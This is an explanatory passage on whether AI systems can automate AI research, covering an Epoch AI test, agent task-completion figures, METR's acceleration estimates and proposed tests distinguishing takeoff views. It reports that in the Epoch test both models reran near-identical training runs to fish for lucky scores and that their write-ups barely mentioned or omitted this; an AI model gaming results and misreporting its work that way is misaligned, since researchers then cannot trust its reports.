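The most direct test of the classic case is whether an AI system can find a better way to train AI systems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat self-distillation policy optimisation, a strong existing technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The existing technique was published too recently for either model to have seen it, and the models had no internet access.

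Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it slowed training down. At equal training times, it achieved only 15%, and even this seems to have come from methods Sol already knew.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A researcher using these results would have had to check every one. This matters for takeoff because a self-improving system would soon stop improving if it kept changes that only seemed to help.

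GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the human technique in training. Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score, though it was still below the original's. Fable 5.1 tried it but stopped after several bad results. Both had trouble making a known technique work, so a lack of new ideas was not the only obstacle.

This result covers only one technique and one type of task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. AI as Normal Technology found something similar in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers graded the results and rejected both.

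Inside the companies, agents do more of the work each month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks its researchers hand to agents. Between March and October, the share that agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

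Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for running models. Bottlenecks matter most when success is this uneven, because a project that needs both kinds of work can go no faster than the harder kind allows.

When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's staff credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agent's poor research judgment. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If output were proportional to staff, this would imply that the agents speed up work by a factor of about 1.7, since the remaining 60% would be doing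 the work of the whole team. This is a rough estimate based on how people feel, and it shouldn't carry much weight alone.

An outside estimate for another company is similar. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

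Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, it is the best public evidence that AI already noticeably speeds up AI development.

A speed-up of 1.9 would also result if 30% of the work couldn't speed up and the rest went about three times as fast. In that case, further automation could raise the speed-up to at most 3.3. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which suggests that the fixed share is smaller or that the company can reduce it.

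### Telling the views apart

Rapid progress alone doesn't favour any of these views. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth factors for computing power per dollar (1.5), spending (2.5) and algorithmic efficiency (3) to get about 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, the computing power effectively available for AI would grow a thousandfold in three years even without self-improvement. The views differ on what would happen if spending and staff stopped growing.

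| View | Main source of gains | With spending and staff held fixed | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Networks that design better networks | Doubling times can get shorter | New weights bring little unless people also supply new tools and ideas |
| Chollet | The whole civilisation | Doubling times get longer | Progress keeps accelerating while people contribute less and less |
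| Evans and colleagues | New ways to organise people and agents | No stated pace | One agent does as well as an organised group that uses the same computing power |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, for frozen weights | Better scaffolds, up to a ceiling | Gains shrink in the end | Every scaffold eventually solves the same problems |

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. In early 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years. Progress on this scale is far from linear, and it has sped up. But spending on AI grew over the same period, METR has changed its tasks, and programs can check many of the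 answers in software. The figures are evidence against a literal reading of Chollet's prediction, but they don't show that AI caused the acceleration.

Tracking whether the speed-up from AI keeps rising would be more informative. If AI makes research 1.9 times as fast and the figure stays there, the result is ordinary progress at a faster rate. In the classic takeoff case, each generation of models should raise the figure further, perhaps from 1.9 this year to 3 next year and 6 the year after. In a laboratory with a persistent bottleneck, the figure would rise for a while and then level off, even as the models kept improving at tasks they already did well. METR could track the figure by repeating its assessment every few months, if the companies let it.

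Researchers could also take one open research problem, such as the training technique in Epoch AI's test, and vary the weights, the scaffold and the number of agents separately while keeping total computing power the same. Large gains from new weights, whatever the scaffold, would support the classic case. If groups did much better than single agents, and groups of different models did better than groups of copies, that would favour the view of Evans and colleagues.

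Chollet's view needs a longer test, because it concerns a system that no longer gets anything new from the rest of civilisation. Researchers could give a group of agents a fixed amount of computing power and everything people had published up to a set date, then let them work for a year without new human ideas, tools or data. Chollet would expect their progress to slow as they used up what they had inherited. If the agents invented their own new notations and methods, and progress sped up once they used them, the claim that culture has to grow slowly would be wrong for machines.
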